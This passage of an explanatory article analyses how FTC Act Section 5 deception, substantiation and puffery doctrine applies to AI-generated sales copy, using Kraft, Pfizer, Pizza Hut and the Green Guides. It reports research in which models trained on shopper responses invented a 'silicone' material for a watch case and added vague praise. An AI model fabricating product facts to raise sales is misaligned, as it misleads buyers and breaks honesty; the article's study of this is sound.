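# Misrepresentation in AI-generated sales copy under Section 5 of the FTC Act

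## What Section 5 forbids and how a model writes a sales pitch

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act is the general US federal ban on deceptive and unfair business conduct toward consumers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. Congress passed the Act in 1914 and has amended Section 5 many times since. Its wording doesn't depend on who or what wrote an advertisement, so it covers sales copy produced by a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce new text piece by piece.

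Sellers now use AI models to write product listings, search ads and social media ads. Like copy written by people, this copy can include a product fact that nobody supplied, praise the product in terms too vague to check, or leave out something a buyer needs to know.

### The wording of the statute

Section 5(a)(1) of the FTC Act (15 U.S.C. § 45(a)(1)) outlaws "unfair methods of competition" and "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". The first phrase belongs mostly to antitrust law. Advertising to consumers usually falls under the second, which prohibits a practice if it is either unfair or deceptive.

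Congress did not define "deceptive" in Section 5, so the FTC did so in a policy statement. The FTC's overview of its powers (2025) sets out the tests for both deceptive and unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances about something material, meaning something likely to affect their choice or conduct regarding a product. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Congress added the unfairness test to the statute as subsection (n) in 1994. Neither test requires an intent to mislead, which matters when a program wrote the text.

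The FTC can bring a case before an administrative law judge, who may recommend an order to stop the practice, or it can ask a federal court for an injunction. A company that violates a final FTC order owes a civil penalty for each violation. This part of the FTC's authority covers ordinary online retailers but not banks, federal credit unions, airlines and a few other businesses.

### From product description to published pitch

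A model writes a sales pitch from a product description and an instruction. In *Moloch's Bargain*, Stanford researchers El and Zou (2025) instructed their models to review the product information and write one paragraph that encourages customers to buy "while staying true to the provided description". The model then produces the paragraph one word or part of a word at a time, each a likely continuation of all the text before it.

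Research on product descriptions treats the task similarly. In *Stick to Facts* (2025), the input is a few keywords about a product's attributes, and the output is a few fluent, attractive sentences. Unlike a story or a poem, the output has to be faithful to those attributes. *EcomWriteBench* (2026), a set of tests for e-commerce writing, adds that marketing copy must meet style and compliance constraints while conveying the product information. The writer, human or machine, therefore has to make the copy both attractive and accurate, and these goals can conflict.

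Commercial tools often work from less than a full product description. Amazon lets sellers supply a few words, an image or a web address, and its system returns a title, bullet points and a description. If the seller gives only an image or sparse details, the system tries to "fill in the blanks", such as colour, style and whether the product needs batteries. Amazon says its AI tools now generate more than 70 percent of required product attributes. Google's system for search ads draws on the advertiser's landing page (the page a click leads to), existing ads and keywords, according to Google's *About text customization in Search campaigns*.

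A person usually has a chance to review the generated copy, though at different stages. Amazon's sellers can edit or reject the text, and by using it they agree that they have reviewed it and that it is accurate and lawful. Amazon's notice to sellers, *Use generative AI to automate product listing creation*, recommends thoroughly checking all product details before publication. When Google's setting is on, the system periodically adds new headlines and runs its own accuracy checks, and the advertiser can monitor the results in a report.

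Because text costs almost nothing to generate, a seller can then try several versions and select the one that sells best. Amazon's *Optimize product content and increase sales with A/B testing* describes a tool that randomly splits shoppers between two versions of a title, description or set of bullet points, and can automatically publish the winner. Amazon's *Product listings with gen AI* describes another tool, which keeps suggesting changes to live listings based on shoppers' behaviour. Google serves its generated lines only if it predicts that they will perform better than the advertiser's own.

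Selection can also go into the model itself. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, did this at Meta, whose tool takes an advertiser's text and offers rewordings of it. They collected past ads that differed only in their text, marked the version with more clicks per view as the better one, and trained a second model to predict such preferences. They then adjusted the writing model to raise this sum:

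r(x, y) − β · KL − α · length(y)

Here x is the input text and y the model's new version. The term r is the predicted appeal, KL measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point, and the last term discourages long ads. The weights β and α set how much drift and length count. No term measures whether y is true or agrees with x, so any faithfulness has to come from the starting model or from the advertiser, who chooses which versions to run.

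In a ten-week trial in early 2024 with 34,849 US advertisers, the method produced a click rate 6.7 percent higher than a model that had only learned to imitate good ads, a rise from about 3.1 to 3.3 percent of views. The trial shows that a company can get more clicks by training a model on what the audience responds to, but it is not evidence that the ads became less accurate.

### Why a pitch contains facts that its input lacks

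Sales copy for a watch case very often names a material, so a model is likely to name one even if the description doesn't. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models produce plausible falsehoods because training and evaluation reward guessing over acknowledging uncertainty. A sales pitch leaves even less room for uncertainty than an exam answer, since hardly any seller would print "material unknown". Leaving the material out would be accurate, but the pitch would have one less selling point.

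Sparse product information makes this worse. El and Zou reproduce one of their product entries, for a refurbished Samsung smartwatch. Its description covers only how Amazon inspects and resells returned goods, so every fact about the watch is in the title. To write a full paragraph of sales pitch from that entry, a model has to either pad heavily or invent some details.

Choosing the pitches that sell best can then raise the share of published pitches that contain invented facts, even if the model doesn't change. Suppose a model invents a product fact in 2 percent of its pitches, independently each time, and a seller generates five versions for each product. The chance that at least one of the five contains an invented fact is 1 − 0.98⁵, or nearly 10 percent. If shoppers have no preference, the seller still publishes an invented fact for about 2 percent of products. If the version with the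 invented fact always wins, the share is nearly 10 percent. With real shoppers, the share will fall somewhere between these figures, or below 2 percent if invented details put them off, but a sales test would probably favour specific and appealing details.

Still, models don't always invent details. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) tested property listings written by a model that was given the price, the number of bedrooms and bathrooms, and the floor area. The check required complete accuracy for some attributes, such as the number of bathrooms, and rough accuracy for others, such as the address. The model's descriptions were mostly faithful. Listings by human realtors contained more of these errors, as did those by a model trained to imitate them. The paper suggests that the original model tended to copy facts from its input, and that this tendency seemed to disappear after training on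 human-written listings. These results may not carry over from houses to watch cases, but they suggest that a full product description protects against invention and that human copy is an imperfect standard for judging models.

### Three pitches for one watch case

El and Zou print extracts from three pitches for a protective case for the Garmin Fenix 5X, a sports watch. One pitch came from a model before it was trained on shoppers' choices, and the other two came from versions trained on those choices in different ways. The product description did not mention silicone.

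The untrained version wrote "Protect your Garmin Fenix 5X" and did not mention a material. One trained version described the case as "Made from high-quality materials", and the other described a "soft and flexible silicone material".

The silicone claim is a *fabricated attribute*, meaning a specific product detail that appears in the pitch but not in the source record. The *source record* is the product description and any other data, received by the model or held by the seller, that the pitch can be checked against. El and Zou call the silicone claim a clear misrepresentation. It is the easiest of the three faults to spot, because the word "silicone" is either in the record or not. A shopper could also act on it, for instance by choosing this case over a hard plastic one.

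"High-quality materials" is *vague praise*. It sounds factual, but it would be hard to name a test that the case could fail. El and Zou place it in a grey area because it is not demonstrably false but may still inflate buyers' expectations. *Beyond Surface Alignment* describes the same difficulty with property listings, where it is debatable whether a vague description of an attribute counts as a hallucination, though some buyers did complain about such language.

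The pitch that leaves out the material makes a mild *omission*. The shopper doesn't learn what the material is but isn't misled about it. In a policy statement on food advertising, the FTC accepts that an omission is not always deceptive, even when the missing information would have helped consumers. If the description had warned that the case blocks the charging socket, a pitch that promised round-the-clock protection and dropped the warning would be much more serious, even though every word in it came from the record.

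### In the record, true, or lawful

El and Zou compared the pitch with the product description, not with the watch case itself, so they did not show that the silicone claim is false. Many soft watch cases are made of silicone, and this one may be too.

Three separate questions are in play. Is the claim in the source record? Is it true of the product? Is it lawful to publish?

Researchers who study model errors distinguish faithfulness to a source from truth. *FaithBench* (2024), a collection of faulty machine-written summaries, separates text that departs from its input from text that conflicts with knowledge of the world. In its example, a passage states that water has a smell. A summary that calls water odourless would be unfaithful to the passage but correct about water. *On A Scale From 1 to 5* (2024) also distinguishes content that contradicts the source from new facts that nobody can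 verify from it. "Silicone" is an unverifiable addition. If the description had specified leather, "silicone" would have been a contradiction and a much stronger sign that something was wrong.

The product description itself can also be wrong. Suppose it does specify silicone, but the manufacturer switched to a cheaper plastic last spring and nobody updated the listing. A model that copies the description perfectly now produces a false advertisement, and checking the pitch against the description won't catch the error. This is why Google, whose system relies heavily on advertisers' web pages as source material, tells advertisers to keep those pages accurate.

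Lawfulness does not follow automatically from either answer. A false detail too trivial to affect anyone's choice is not material, and so not deceptive under Section 5. A true claim can still get the seller into trouble. Objective claims carry an implication that valid evidence supports them, as the FTC explains in the food statement, and an advertiser needs a reasonable basis for such a claim at the time it makes it. A seller who publishes "silicone" because a model wrote it, and who has no other ground for believing it, has a problem even if the guess turns out to be right. (If the supplier's specification sheet was in a drawer all along, the position is different. The model never saw the sheet, but the seller holds it and can rely on it.)

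The three questions also call for different work. A person or a program can compare a pitch with a record by reading both. Somebody has to examine the case, or get reliable documents from the manufacturer, to learn whether it is silicone. Answering the legal question means judging how reasonable shoppers would understand the whole advertisement. El and Zou offer an opinion on that legal question when they write that statements like the silicone claim could reasonably be deemed unfair or deceptive, but they base it on evidence about whether pitches match the record.

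Section 5 applies to the advertisement and the advertiser, not the model. The FTC looks at the overall impression an ad creates, which is the same whether a copywriter made up the silicone claim, a model did, or it was chosen from five drafts by a sales test. Section 5 directs the FTC to act against "persons, partnerships, or corporations", and a language model is none of these. An unpublished silicone pitch has misled no shopper, but once a seller publishes it, the claim is the seller's.

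## Invented product facts and the test for deception

When a model calls a watch case "silicone" without having been given that fact, the seller who publishes the pitch can violate Section 5 in two ways. The claim is false if the case is made of another material. Even if the case is silicone, the claim is deceptive if the seller had no good reason to believe it when the pitch was published. The FTC treats both as deception but needs different evidence for each.

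The general test comes from the *Policy Statement on Deception*, a letter that the FTC (1983) sent to the chairman of a congressional committee. The letter draws together the main principles of the FTC's earlier decisions, and two commissioners dissented from it. It is not a statute, but courts apply the same test. *Federal Trade Commission Advertising Enforcement*, an outline by FTC staff (Fair, 2019), also uses it.

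The test has three elements: a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead, the viewpoint of a reasonable consumer, and materiality.

The policy statements and court decisions on deception set a standard for sellers, but they don't show how often sellers violate it. The main ones predate language models by decades, and their cases are those the FTC chose to pursue, not a sample of all advertising. Finding out how often a model invents a product's material therefore requires measuring it.

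### What an advertisement claims

The FTC defines a misrepresentation as "an express or implied statement contrary to fact", so it has to establish what an advertisement claims before deciding whether the claim is true.

An express claim states a fact outright, while an implied claim conveys it indirectly. Judge Flaum (1992), in *Kraft, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, illustrated the difference with a car that gets only 10 miles per gallon. One advertisement states that it gets 30. Another names the car the "Miser", shows it passing one petrol station after another and calls it inexpensive to operate. Both are deceptive, the first expressly and the second by implication.

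"Soft and flexible silicone material" is an express claim. A model could imply the same thing by writing that the watch case has "the same soft grip as your silicone phone case". Many shoppers would conclude that the watch case was silicone, even though the pitch doesn't state its material.

The FTC judges an advertisement by its *net impression*, the overall message that a reasonable consumer takes from it. One court described this as viewing "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". To find implied claims, the FTC looks at the whole document, at which phrases are next to each other, and at the nature of the claim and the transaction. The Listerine mouthwash label, for example, put a line about killing germs by the million just before a line about colds and sore throats. The FTC concluded that the label implied Listerine would prevent or cure colds, although neither line made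 that claim on its own.

In online listings, a generated paragraph often sits above a table of specifications. Suppose the paragraph says "silicone" and the table correctly says "thermoplastic polyurethane", a soft plastic. The table doesn't necessarily correct the false impression. According to the FTC, accurate details lower down do not always correct a false headline, since some reasonable readers may read only the headline, and fine print may not be enough either. It depends on how people use the page. In a case about a contest, the FTC accepted that the body of an advertisement had corrected a possibly misleading headline, because nobody could enter the contest without reading the body.

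### Kraft and the five ounces of milk

The *Kraft* case shows how the FTC interprets an advertisement and when it needs survey evidence to do so. In the early 1980s, Kraft was losing customers to cheaper imitation cheese slices, so it ran ads telling parents that each slice of Kraft Singles was made from five ounces of milk and that children need calcium.

The milk figure was true, but processing removes about 30 percent of the calcium, so a slice had only as much calcium as 3.5 ounces of milk. Most imitation slices had roughly as much calcium as Kraft's.

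The FTC accused Kraft of implying that a slice has as much calcium as five ounces of milk and that it has more calcium than most imitation slices. Kraft conceded that both claims would be false but denied making them.

The FTC identified the words and pictures that conveyed the first claim in one television advertisement. The script said that Kraft "has five ounces per slice", repeated the figure, and used "so" to connect the milk with the calcium that a child's bones need. Viewers also saw milk filling a glass to a five-ounce mark. Kraft later changed "has" to "is made from" and added an on-screen note giving the correct figure of 70 percent. The administrative law judge who first heard the case found these changes too confusing and inconspicuous to dispel the impression.

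The commissioners found the implied claims by viewing the advertisements themselves. Kraft argued that five commissioners cannot know what ordinary viewers infer, and that the FTC should need outside evidence, such as a consumer survey, whenever it alleges an implied claim.

The appeals court disagreed. Flaum held that the FTC may rely on its own reasoned analysis as long as the implied claim is reasonably clear from the face of the advertisement. Implied claims range from the obvious to the barely discernible, and the FTC may not search for barely imaginable ones. If it cannot confidently determine the meaning from the advertisement itself, it turns to outside evidence. A survey of what people thought after reading the advertisement is the most convincing, but expert opinion and consumer testimony also count.

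The FTC has applied this limit to itself. In an earlier case about unmarked craft goods sold in Alaska, its lawyers alleged that buyers mistook the goods for handmade work by Alaska Natives. The lawyers hadn't shown that buyers assumed this, and the FTC dismissed the complaint.

Kraft still had a point, because an advertiser will sometimes struggle to predict which claims the Commission will find in an advertisement. Even experienced readers can differ. The administrative law judge found that a second group of Kraft's advertisements claimed superiority over imitation slices, and the commissioners found that they didn't. Flaum accepted that the policy argument for surveys had force. Judge Manion, who agreed with the outcome, worried that cautious advertisers would retreat to advertisements with little or no information about the product.

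An invented product fact seldom raises this difficulty. The meaning of "silicone material" is plain, and even Kraft did not object to the FTC interpreting express claims on its own. The harder cases will be pitches in which the model combines accurate facts in a way that suggests something false, as Kraft's copywriters did.

### Which shoppers count

An advertiser isn't liable for every misunderstanding of its ads. In the FTC's example, a few people may believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but a bakery elsewhere can use the name because only an insignificant and unrepresentative group believes this.

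A reading can be reasonable even if most consumers don't share it, so a claim is deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers on a material point. The FTC set no percentage for "significant". If reasonable people take two meanings from a claim and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. The FTC confirmed in its later statement on food advertising that this holds even when the innocent reading is equally possible.

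Some shoppers probably use "silicone" loosely for anything soft and rubbery, so a seller of a polyurethane case might argue that the word only described how the case feels. Evidence that many people use the word that way would not be enough, because the claim could still mislead a significant minority who reasonably took it to name the material.

When a seller aims a pitch at a particular group, the FTC also considers how a reasonable member of that group would respond. It judges a drug advertisement aimed at doctors in light of what doctors know, and an advertisement for a supposed cure aimed at terminally ill people in light of their greater susceptibility to exaggerated promises. If a model adapts its pitch to different buyers, the same sentence could be deceptive for one audience but not another.

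### Whether the fact matters to a buyer

A false claim is deceptive only if it is material, but the FTC can often presume materiality instead of proving it. It presumes that express claims are material, as are implied claims that evidence shows the seller intended to make. It also treats claims as material if they significantly involve health, safety or other matters that would concern a reasonable consumer. Depending on the facts, it may presume that claims about a product's central characteristics are material. The FTC has found information about a product's purpose, safety, effectiveness or cost material, and considers information about durability, performance, warranties or quality likely to be material.

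Calling the case silicone is an express claim, and the material of a protective case is arguably a central characteristic as well. The FTC would only have to show that the difference between silicone and polyurethane is likely to affect what people buy, not that silicone protects a watch better.

The presumption for express claims fits generated copy a little awkwardly. The FTC justifies it with a remark by the Supreme Court that a business's willingness to advertise reflects a belief that consumers are interested, but perhaps nobody at the company decided to mention silicone. If the seller tested several pitches and kept the winner, the sales figures are some evidence of consumer interest, although that pitch may have won for other reasons. The awkward fit probably won't help many sellers, since the FTC can also argue that what a product is made of is a central characteristic.

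A seller can try to rebut the presumption. For the watch case, the seller could show shoppers the same case at the same price, labeled "silicone" for half of them and "polyurethane" for the other half. If both groups bought at the same rate, the seller would have good evidence that the false word made no difference. The FTC could point to higher prices for silicone cases, a reliable survey or credible testimony.

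Kraft attempted such a rebuttal and failed. In one of its surveys, only 1.7 percent of respondents said they would stop buying Singles if they learned how processing affects the calcium. The FTC preferred other survey results, in which 71 percent rated calcium as extremely or very important to their decision to buy. It also noted that Kraft had kept running the advertisements after warnings from a television network, its own advertising agency and a consumer group. An executive had recommended leaving the text alone because sales were growing. The court found the FTC's inference reasonable. Kraft objected that caring about calcium is different from caring about the gap between 70 and 100 percent. The 71 percent figure alone doesn't refute this, but expert witnesses had agreed that consumers would prefer the slice with the full amount.

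Even when all three elements are present, the FTC may choose not to bring a small case. It looks closely before acting on an inexpensive product that people buy often and can easily evaluate, because a seller who depends on repeat purchases has little reason to lie. That reasoning applies less to a watch case, which is inexpensive, but which few people buy every month and most couldn't tell by touch was silicone or a similar plastic.

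### Why the model's state of mind is irrelevant

What the writer believed is not part of this test. The FTC asks whether an advertisement is likely to mislead, not whether it has deceived anyone, and Fair confirms that the agency need not prove actual injury to consumers.

The FTC challenged Intuit's advertisements for a "free" edition of its TurboTax tax software that most American taxpayers could not use. In the appeals court decision, *Intuit, Incorporated v. Federal Trade Commission*, Judge Jones (2026) compared the FTC's claim with a traditional fraud action. A fraud claim requires, among other things, that the speaker knew the statement was false or made it without knowing whether it was true, that somebody relied on it, and that it caused injury. The FTC does not have to produce evidence of fraudulent intent or damage in a deceptive advertising case under Section 5.

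So it doesn't matter whether the model "knew" the case wasn't silicone, or whether a language model can know or intend anything. The seller also can't avoid liability by showing that it didn't know the copy said "silicone."

The seller's state of mind does matter in two narrower ways. The FTC can presume that an implied claim is material if there is evidence that the company meant to convey it. Deliberate conduct can also justify a wider order. The order against Kraft covered all its cheeses and related products, not just Singles, partly because the company kept running the ads after repeated warnings. A seller that learns its system invents materials and leaves it running would be in a similar position.

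The *Intuit* decision changed who may decide a deception case, but not the definition of deception. Jones held that deceptive advertising claims are so close to traditional court actions for fraud and deceit that a federal court must hear them, not an administrative law judge inside the FTC. The court threw out the FTC's 20-year order on that ground, without deciding whether the advertisements were deceptive. Cooley's *Fifth Circuit Holds FTC Adjudication of Deceptive Advertising Claims Is Unconstitutional* (2026) calls this a fundamental disruption of the agency's approach to enforcement in the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

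The change of forum could affect how much the FTC has to prove. In *Kraft*, the appeals court deferred to the commissioners' reading of the advertisements, partly because of their experience with advertising. In a federal trial the FTC is one of the parties, and a judge may want a survey before accepting its view of an implied claim. For an express claim like "silicone", the forum should matter much less.

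### The basis a seller needs before publishing

The discussion so far concerns false or misleading claims about the product. A separate requirement, called *substantiation*, is that advertisers have a reasonable basis for a claim before they publish it.

The rule goes back to *Pfizer*, a 1972 FTC decision about Pfizer's advertising claim that a product would anaesthetise nerves in sunburned skin. According to the law firm Davis+Gilbert, the FTC decided that the company needed support for such claims before making them. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a law-review note, quotes the FTC's warning that an advertiser who makes a claim without a reasonable basis violates Section 5 even if the claim is true.

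The FTC explained in a 1984 policy statement on substantiation why a true claim can be deceptive. When a company makes an objective claim about a product, people assume that the company has grounds for it. They would be less likely to rely on the claim if they knew it was a guess. An advertiser who makes an unsupported claim therefore falsely implies that it has grounds, even if the claim is true.

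How much support is enough depends on six factors from *Pfizer*:

- the type of claim
- the product
- the consequences if the claim is false
- the benefits if it is true
- the cost of developing support for it
- the amount of support that experts in the field consider reasonable

For a silicone watch case, these factors support a modest requirement. The claim is specific and easy to check. Most buyers would lose only a few dollars and some convenience if it were false, and a true claim helps people find the kind of case they want. Emailing the manufacturer costs almost nothing. Experts would probably accept a reliable specification sheet without laboratory tests of every case. The requirement would be stricter if the pitch recommended the case to people with a latex allergy, because a false claim could then injure someone.

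A claim's wording can increase the evidence it requires, so an advertiser that writes "tests prove" needs the tests. If a model expands "silicone" into "lab-tested silicone", the seller has a second claim to support, and a specification sheet may not cover it. The FTC also expects a firm to have support in advance for the reasonable interpretations of its advertisements, including implied claims.

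Suppose that nine out of ten soft watch cases are silicone, and that a model has learned to call all of them silicone. Across 1,000 listings it would be wrong 100 times, and the seller would not know which listings were wrong. The model's guess reflects what such cases are usually made of, but the advertisement makes a claim about one particular case. The 1984 statement doesn't address machine-written copy, but when the seller could get the correct answer by sending an email, it is hard to see how relying on the guess as a basis for the claim would satisfy the *Pfizer* factors.

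### If the case is not silicone

Suppose the seller published the pitch and the case is actually made of polyurethane. "Silicone" is an express claim, so the FTC can establish its meaning without a consumer survey. The claim is false, and a reasonable shopper would believe it. It is also presumed material unless the seller proves otherwise. The FTC doesn't have to show that a customer was disappointed or that anyone intended to lie.

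In a case against Sears, the FTC rejected a money-back guarantee as a defence, because a refund doesn't make up for the time and expense of returning a large item and finding a replacement. The same principle applies if the seller offers refunds on the watch case, although a watch case is less trouble to return than a major appliance. A guarantee that the seller honours can still influence whether the FTC decides to pursue the matter.

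Evidence that a claim was false can be gathered after the claim is published. The FTC could buy the product today, have a laboratory analyse its material, and use the result against a pitch from last year. If nobody had checked the material before publication, the FTC could also charge that the seller lacked a reasonable basis for the claim.

### If it is silicone but nobody checked

Now suppose the model guessed correctly and the case really is silicone. The seller gave the model a description that didn't name the material, had no other information, and published the copy without reading it.

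Although nobody can call the product claim false, shoppers would have assumed that the seller had a basis for it, and the seller had none. In the 1984 statement, the FTC wrote that firms violate Section 5 "as a matter of law" if they lack a reasonable basis for their claims before publishing them.

If the FTC asks questions, the seller will presumably contact the manufacturer and receive a document confirming the silicone claim. That document can't serve as the missing basis for the claim, because the seller got it after the advertisement ran. But when later evidence proves a claim true, the FTC considers a complaint "often inappropriate", especially when it needs its resources for other cases. The seller has therefore probably broken the law but probably won't face a complaint. If the FTC does proceed, it may issue a narrower order.

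The position is less clear if the seller had the manufacturer's specification sheet on file before publication but nobody consulted it. The FTC requires a firm to "possess and rely upon" the basis for its claims. This seller possessed the evidence, but it is doubtful that the seller relied on it. The seller is still better off than one with nothing on file, and it could have removed the doubt by checking the pitch against the sheet.

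In both the polyurethane and silicone cases, the seller made the mistake of publishing a specific claim without checking it, and whether the claim was true was a matter of luck. This is a good reason to require the check before publication, since a seller who waits for complaints will learn of false claims only after people have bought the product.

### What absence from the source record proves

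The FTC defines a misrepresentation as a statement contrary to fact, so El and Zou's evidence doesn't fully support the label they gave the silicone claim. A description that doesn't mention the material doesn't contradict the claim.

Their comparison does show that the description given to the model didn't support "silicone". A real seller would then have reason to look for a specification sheet, an email from the supplier or an earlier inspection. If the seller had no such evidence, it lacked a reasonable basis for the claim, even if the case is silicone. El and Zou's experiment had no real seller who might have held such evidence, so it can't show whether the claim was substantiated either.

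The distinction affects how to read any count of invented facts. If none of the descriptions in the 1,000 listings names a material, a checker that compares pitches with descriptions would correctly flag all 1,000 silicone claims as unsupported, but only 100 would be false. Reporting 1,000 false claims would therefore overstate the number tenfold, though the 900 claims that happen to be true still raise a problem under the substantiation rule.

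A seller can deal with both problems before publication. If a pitch contains a fact that isn't in the record, the seller can find evidence for the fact and add it to the record, or delete it from the pitch. For the watch case, the seller can ask the manufacturer what it is made of, or leave out the word "silicone".

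## Vague praise and missing facts

After a seller deletes "silicone" from a pitch, the seller, or the model on its next attempt, can write "high-quality materials" instead or not mention materials at all. Neither version contains a specific fact to check against the source record, and the law usually allows both. Either becomes deceptive when the praise or the omission leads reasonable shoppers to believe something false.

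### Why sellers may boast

*Puffery* is praise so vague or plainly exaggerated that ordinary consumers do not rely on it as fact. In its 1983 policy statement, the FTC wrote that it generally will not pursue such claims. This follows from the test for deception, since a boast that nobody takes seriously is unlikely to mislead anyone. For the same reason, a seller needs no evidence for puffery. In *Pfizer*, the FTC observed that neither it nor consumers would expect documentation for mere puffing.

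The FTC also tends not to challenge claims about taste, feel, appearance or smell, or opinions whose source and limits consumers understand. In "soft and flexible silicone material", the word "soft" describes how the case feels and would rarely be challenged by itself, but "silicone" is a factual claim about what the case contains.

An opinion loses this protection if nobody honestly holds it, if the advertiser misrepresents the expertise or basis behind it, or if people reasonably understand it as a statement of fact. Generated copy could fail the honesty requirement, because a model can easily write "our team's favourite case this year" for a company whose team has never tried it. Nobody there holds that opinion, so the seller could not defend the line as honest.

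Exaggeration is not always a defence. The company Jay Norris advertised a television antenna as an "electronic miracle" and argued that this was puffery. The FTC accepted that people use "miracle" loosely. But the rest of the advertisement was full of grossly exaggerated claims, and alongside them the phrase would make people more likely to believe the antenna outperformed other types.

### When praise becomes a factual claim

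*Advertising Basics*, a law firm's desk reference by Brewster, Rafter and colleagues, lists advertising phrases that courts have classified as puffery or factual claims. "Best Beer in America" and "the Most Advanced Home Gaming System in the Universe" were puffery. "50% Less Mowing" and "stops pain immediately" were factual claims. So was "longer engine life and better engine protection". It has no number and uses the word "better", but an engineer could test it. In a laundry detergent case, one court treated "whiter is not possible" as an implied comparison with chlorine bleach, but dismissed "hit the white spot with just one shot" as vague boasting.

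Most of these decisions come from lawsuits under the Lanham Act, a federal law that companies use to sue competitors over false advertising. Judges applying it distinguish fact from opinion in the same way as under Section 5. Praise usually counts as a factual claim if it includes a number, a named property or a testable comparison.

The surrounding advertisement can do so too. In the Fifth Circuit's *Pizza Hut, Inc. v. Papa John's International, Inc.* (2000), another Lanham Act case, Pizza Hut challenged its rival's slogan, "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." A jury found the slogan false or misleading, and the trial court banned it and awarded Pizza Hut about $468,000. The appeals court first considered the slogan by itself. It defined a statement of fact as one that somebody can judge true or false and verify with evidence. The court held that the slogan alone was puffery, because which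 of two ingredients is better, without further description, is a matter of taste. It found it hard to think of any product for which "better" alone is measurable.

But Papa John's had also run advertisements that explained the slogan. The company told viewers that it made its sauce from fresh tomatoes while competitors used remanufactured paste, and that it made its dough with filtered water and gave the yeast several days to work. Although Pizza Hut accepted that all this was true, the evidence allowed the jury to find that none of it made a demonstrable difference to the sauce or the dough. A reasonable viewer who saw the slogan at the end of such an advertisement would take "better" to mean that the tomatoes, the dough and the water improved the pizza, and in that sense the slogan was misleading.

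Papa John's won anyway, because Pizza Hut had not proved that the message affected what people bought. Pizza Hut relied on a tracking study in which 48 percent of respondents believed that Papa John's had better ingredients than other national chains. The study couldn't show whether they got this belief from the advertisements or from eating the pizza. Pizza Hut also argued that executives at Papa John's had wanted to create that belief, but the court did not accept their intent as evidence that consumers relied on the message. The FTC could prove its case more easily on the same facts, since it can infer materiality from evidence of such intent.

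The same mistake can easily occur in generated pitches. A model writing a whole paragraph may follow "high-quality" with reasons, and each reason can give the phrase a testable meaning.

### When vagueness counts against the seller

Vagueness protected the bare pizza slogan, but it makes environmental claims harder to defend. The FTC's *Guides for the Use of Environmental Marketing Claims* (2012), usually called the Green Guides, advise sellers not to call a product "eco-friendly" without explaining how. The FTC reasons that such phrases are hard to interpret and likely to convey many meanings. Shoppers may conclude that the product has specific and far-reaching benefits, or even that it does no environmental harm at all. The seller must be able to support every reasonable interpretation, and the FTC's short summary of the guides calls broad claims of this kind difficult to substantiate,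 "if not impossible".

One example in the guides is packaging advertised as "Greener than our previous packaging" that weighs 15 percent less than the old packaging but is otherwise no better. The FTC considers the claim deceptive because reasonable consumers would expect other significant improvements as well. The seller can fix it by stating the weight reduction clearly beside the claim, as long as the lighter packaging is better for the environment overall and nothing else in the advertisement misleads. Pictures can raise the same problem. In another example, an advertisement shows a laser printer in a bird's nest in a dense forest, with the words "Buy our printer. Make a change." The FTC would take that as a claim of far-reaching environmental benefits, although the text doesn't mention the environment.

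The FTC's Green Guides are not binding rules, and in any case based on them the agency must still prove a violation of Section 5. The FTC began reviewing the guides in 2022, but according to *What's Next for the Green Guides* (Mon and Rogers, 2025), it had not issued a new version by March 2025. The guides were still among the federal regulations in July 2026.

Calling a pizza "better" is harmless and calling a product "eco-friendly" is not, because people understand the two claims differently. Pizza buyers know that tastes differ, and they can judge for themselves after one bite. A product's effect on the environment is not a matter of taste, and shoppers have almost no way to observe it, so they can reasonably assume that the seller knows something they don't.

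### Testing "high-quality materials"

El and Zou write that "high-quality materials", the phrase one of their trained models used for the watch case, "leans toward misrepresentation". Section 5 has no such intermediate category. If a significant minority of reasonable shoppers infer a fact from the phrase, the seller needs a basis for that fact; otherwise the phrase is puffery and requires no basis.

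There is a good argument that "high-quality materials" is puffery. It is very close to "Better Ingredients", but milder, since it makes no comparison with competitors. The FTC's policy statement cites a definition of opinion that includes judgements about quality, and no laboratory test could establish when plastic becomes high-quality. Sellers of both cheap and expensive cases can use the phrase, and shoppers have probably learned to discount it.

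The argument for an implied claim starts with online shoppers, who can't handle the case before paying. "Made from" normally introduces what a product consists of, so some shoppers may infer that the material won't crack within weeks, or at least that it is better than what the cheapest cases use. Those shoppers would be wrong if the seller chose the cheapest plastic on the market. The mistake would probably matter to them, since the FTC regards information about quality and durability as likely to be material.

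This second argument shows that the inference would matter if shoppers drew it, but not that they draw it. The FTC dismissed its complaint about unmarked Alaskan crafts for lack of that kind of proof. So "high-quality materials" on its own is more likely to be puffery than misrepresentation.

El and Zou are right that a technically true claim can still deceive by raising expectations too high. The Green Guides give the example of a lawn mower advertised with "improved fuel efficiency" after a gain of a tenth of one percent. The mower's maker exaggerated the importance of a real measurement, but the phrase "high-quality materials" contains no measurement.

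The rest of the sentence could change this. The extract that El and Zou print stops at "this case provides". If the model went on to write "a stylish look", the phrase remains puffery. If it wrote "protection that won't crack in the cold", anyone with a freezer could test the claim. Small changes of wording can have large effects, as these invented lines show:

| Wording in a watch-case pitch | Likely treatment | Reason |
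|---|---|---|
| "The case your watch deserves" | Puffery | There is nothing to test |
| "High-quality materials" | Puffery, if it stands alone | It is a judgement with no stated measure |
| "High-quality materials that won't crack in the cold" | Factual claim | A freezer test could disprove it |
| "Protects better than Garmin's own case" | Factual claim | It compares a testable property with a named product |
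| "Eco-friendly materials" | Broad factual claim | Shoppers may expect far-reaching benefits |

A survey could settle whether the doubtful entry, "high-quality materials," makes a claim about durability. Researchers would show one group of shoppers the pitch with the phrase and another group the pitch without it, then ask both groups how long they expect the case to last. If those who saw the phrase expect an extra year of use, the seller has made a durability claim and needs support for it.

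Sales figures would be weaker evidence, since people may like the sound of a phrase without it making them believe anything specific. Still, a seller whose own tests show that "high-quality materials" raises sales will find it awkward to argue that buyers ignore the phrase.

### Half-truths and misleading silence

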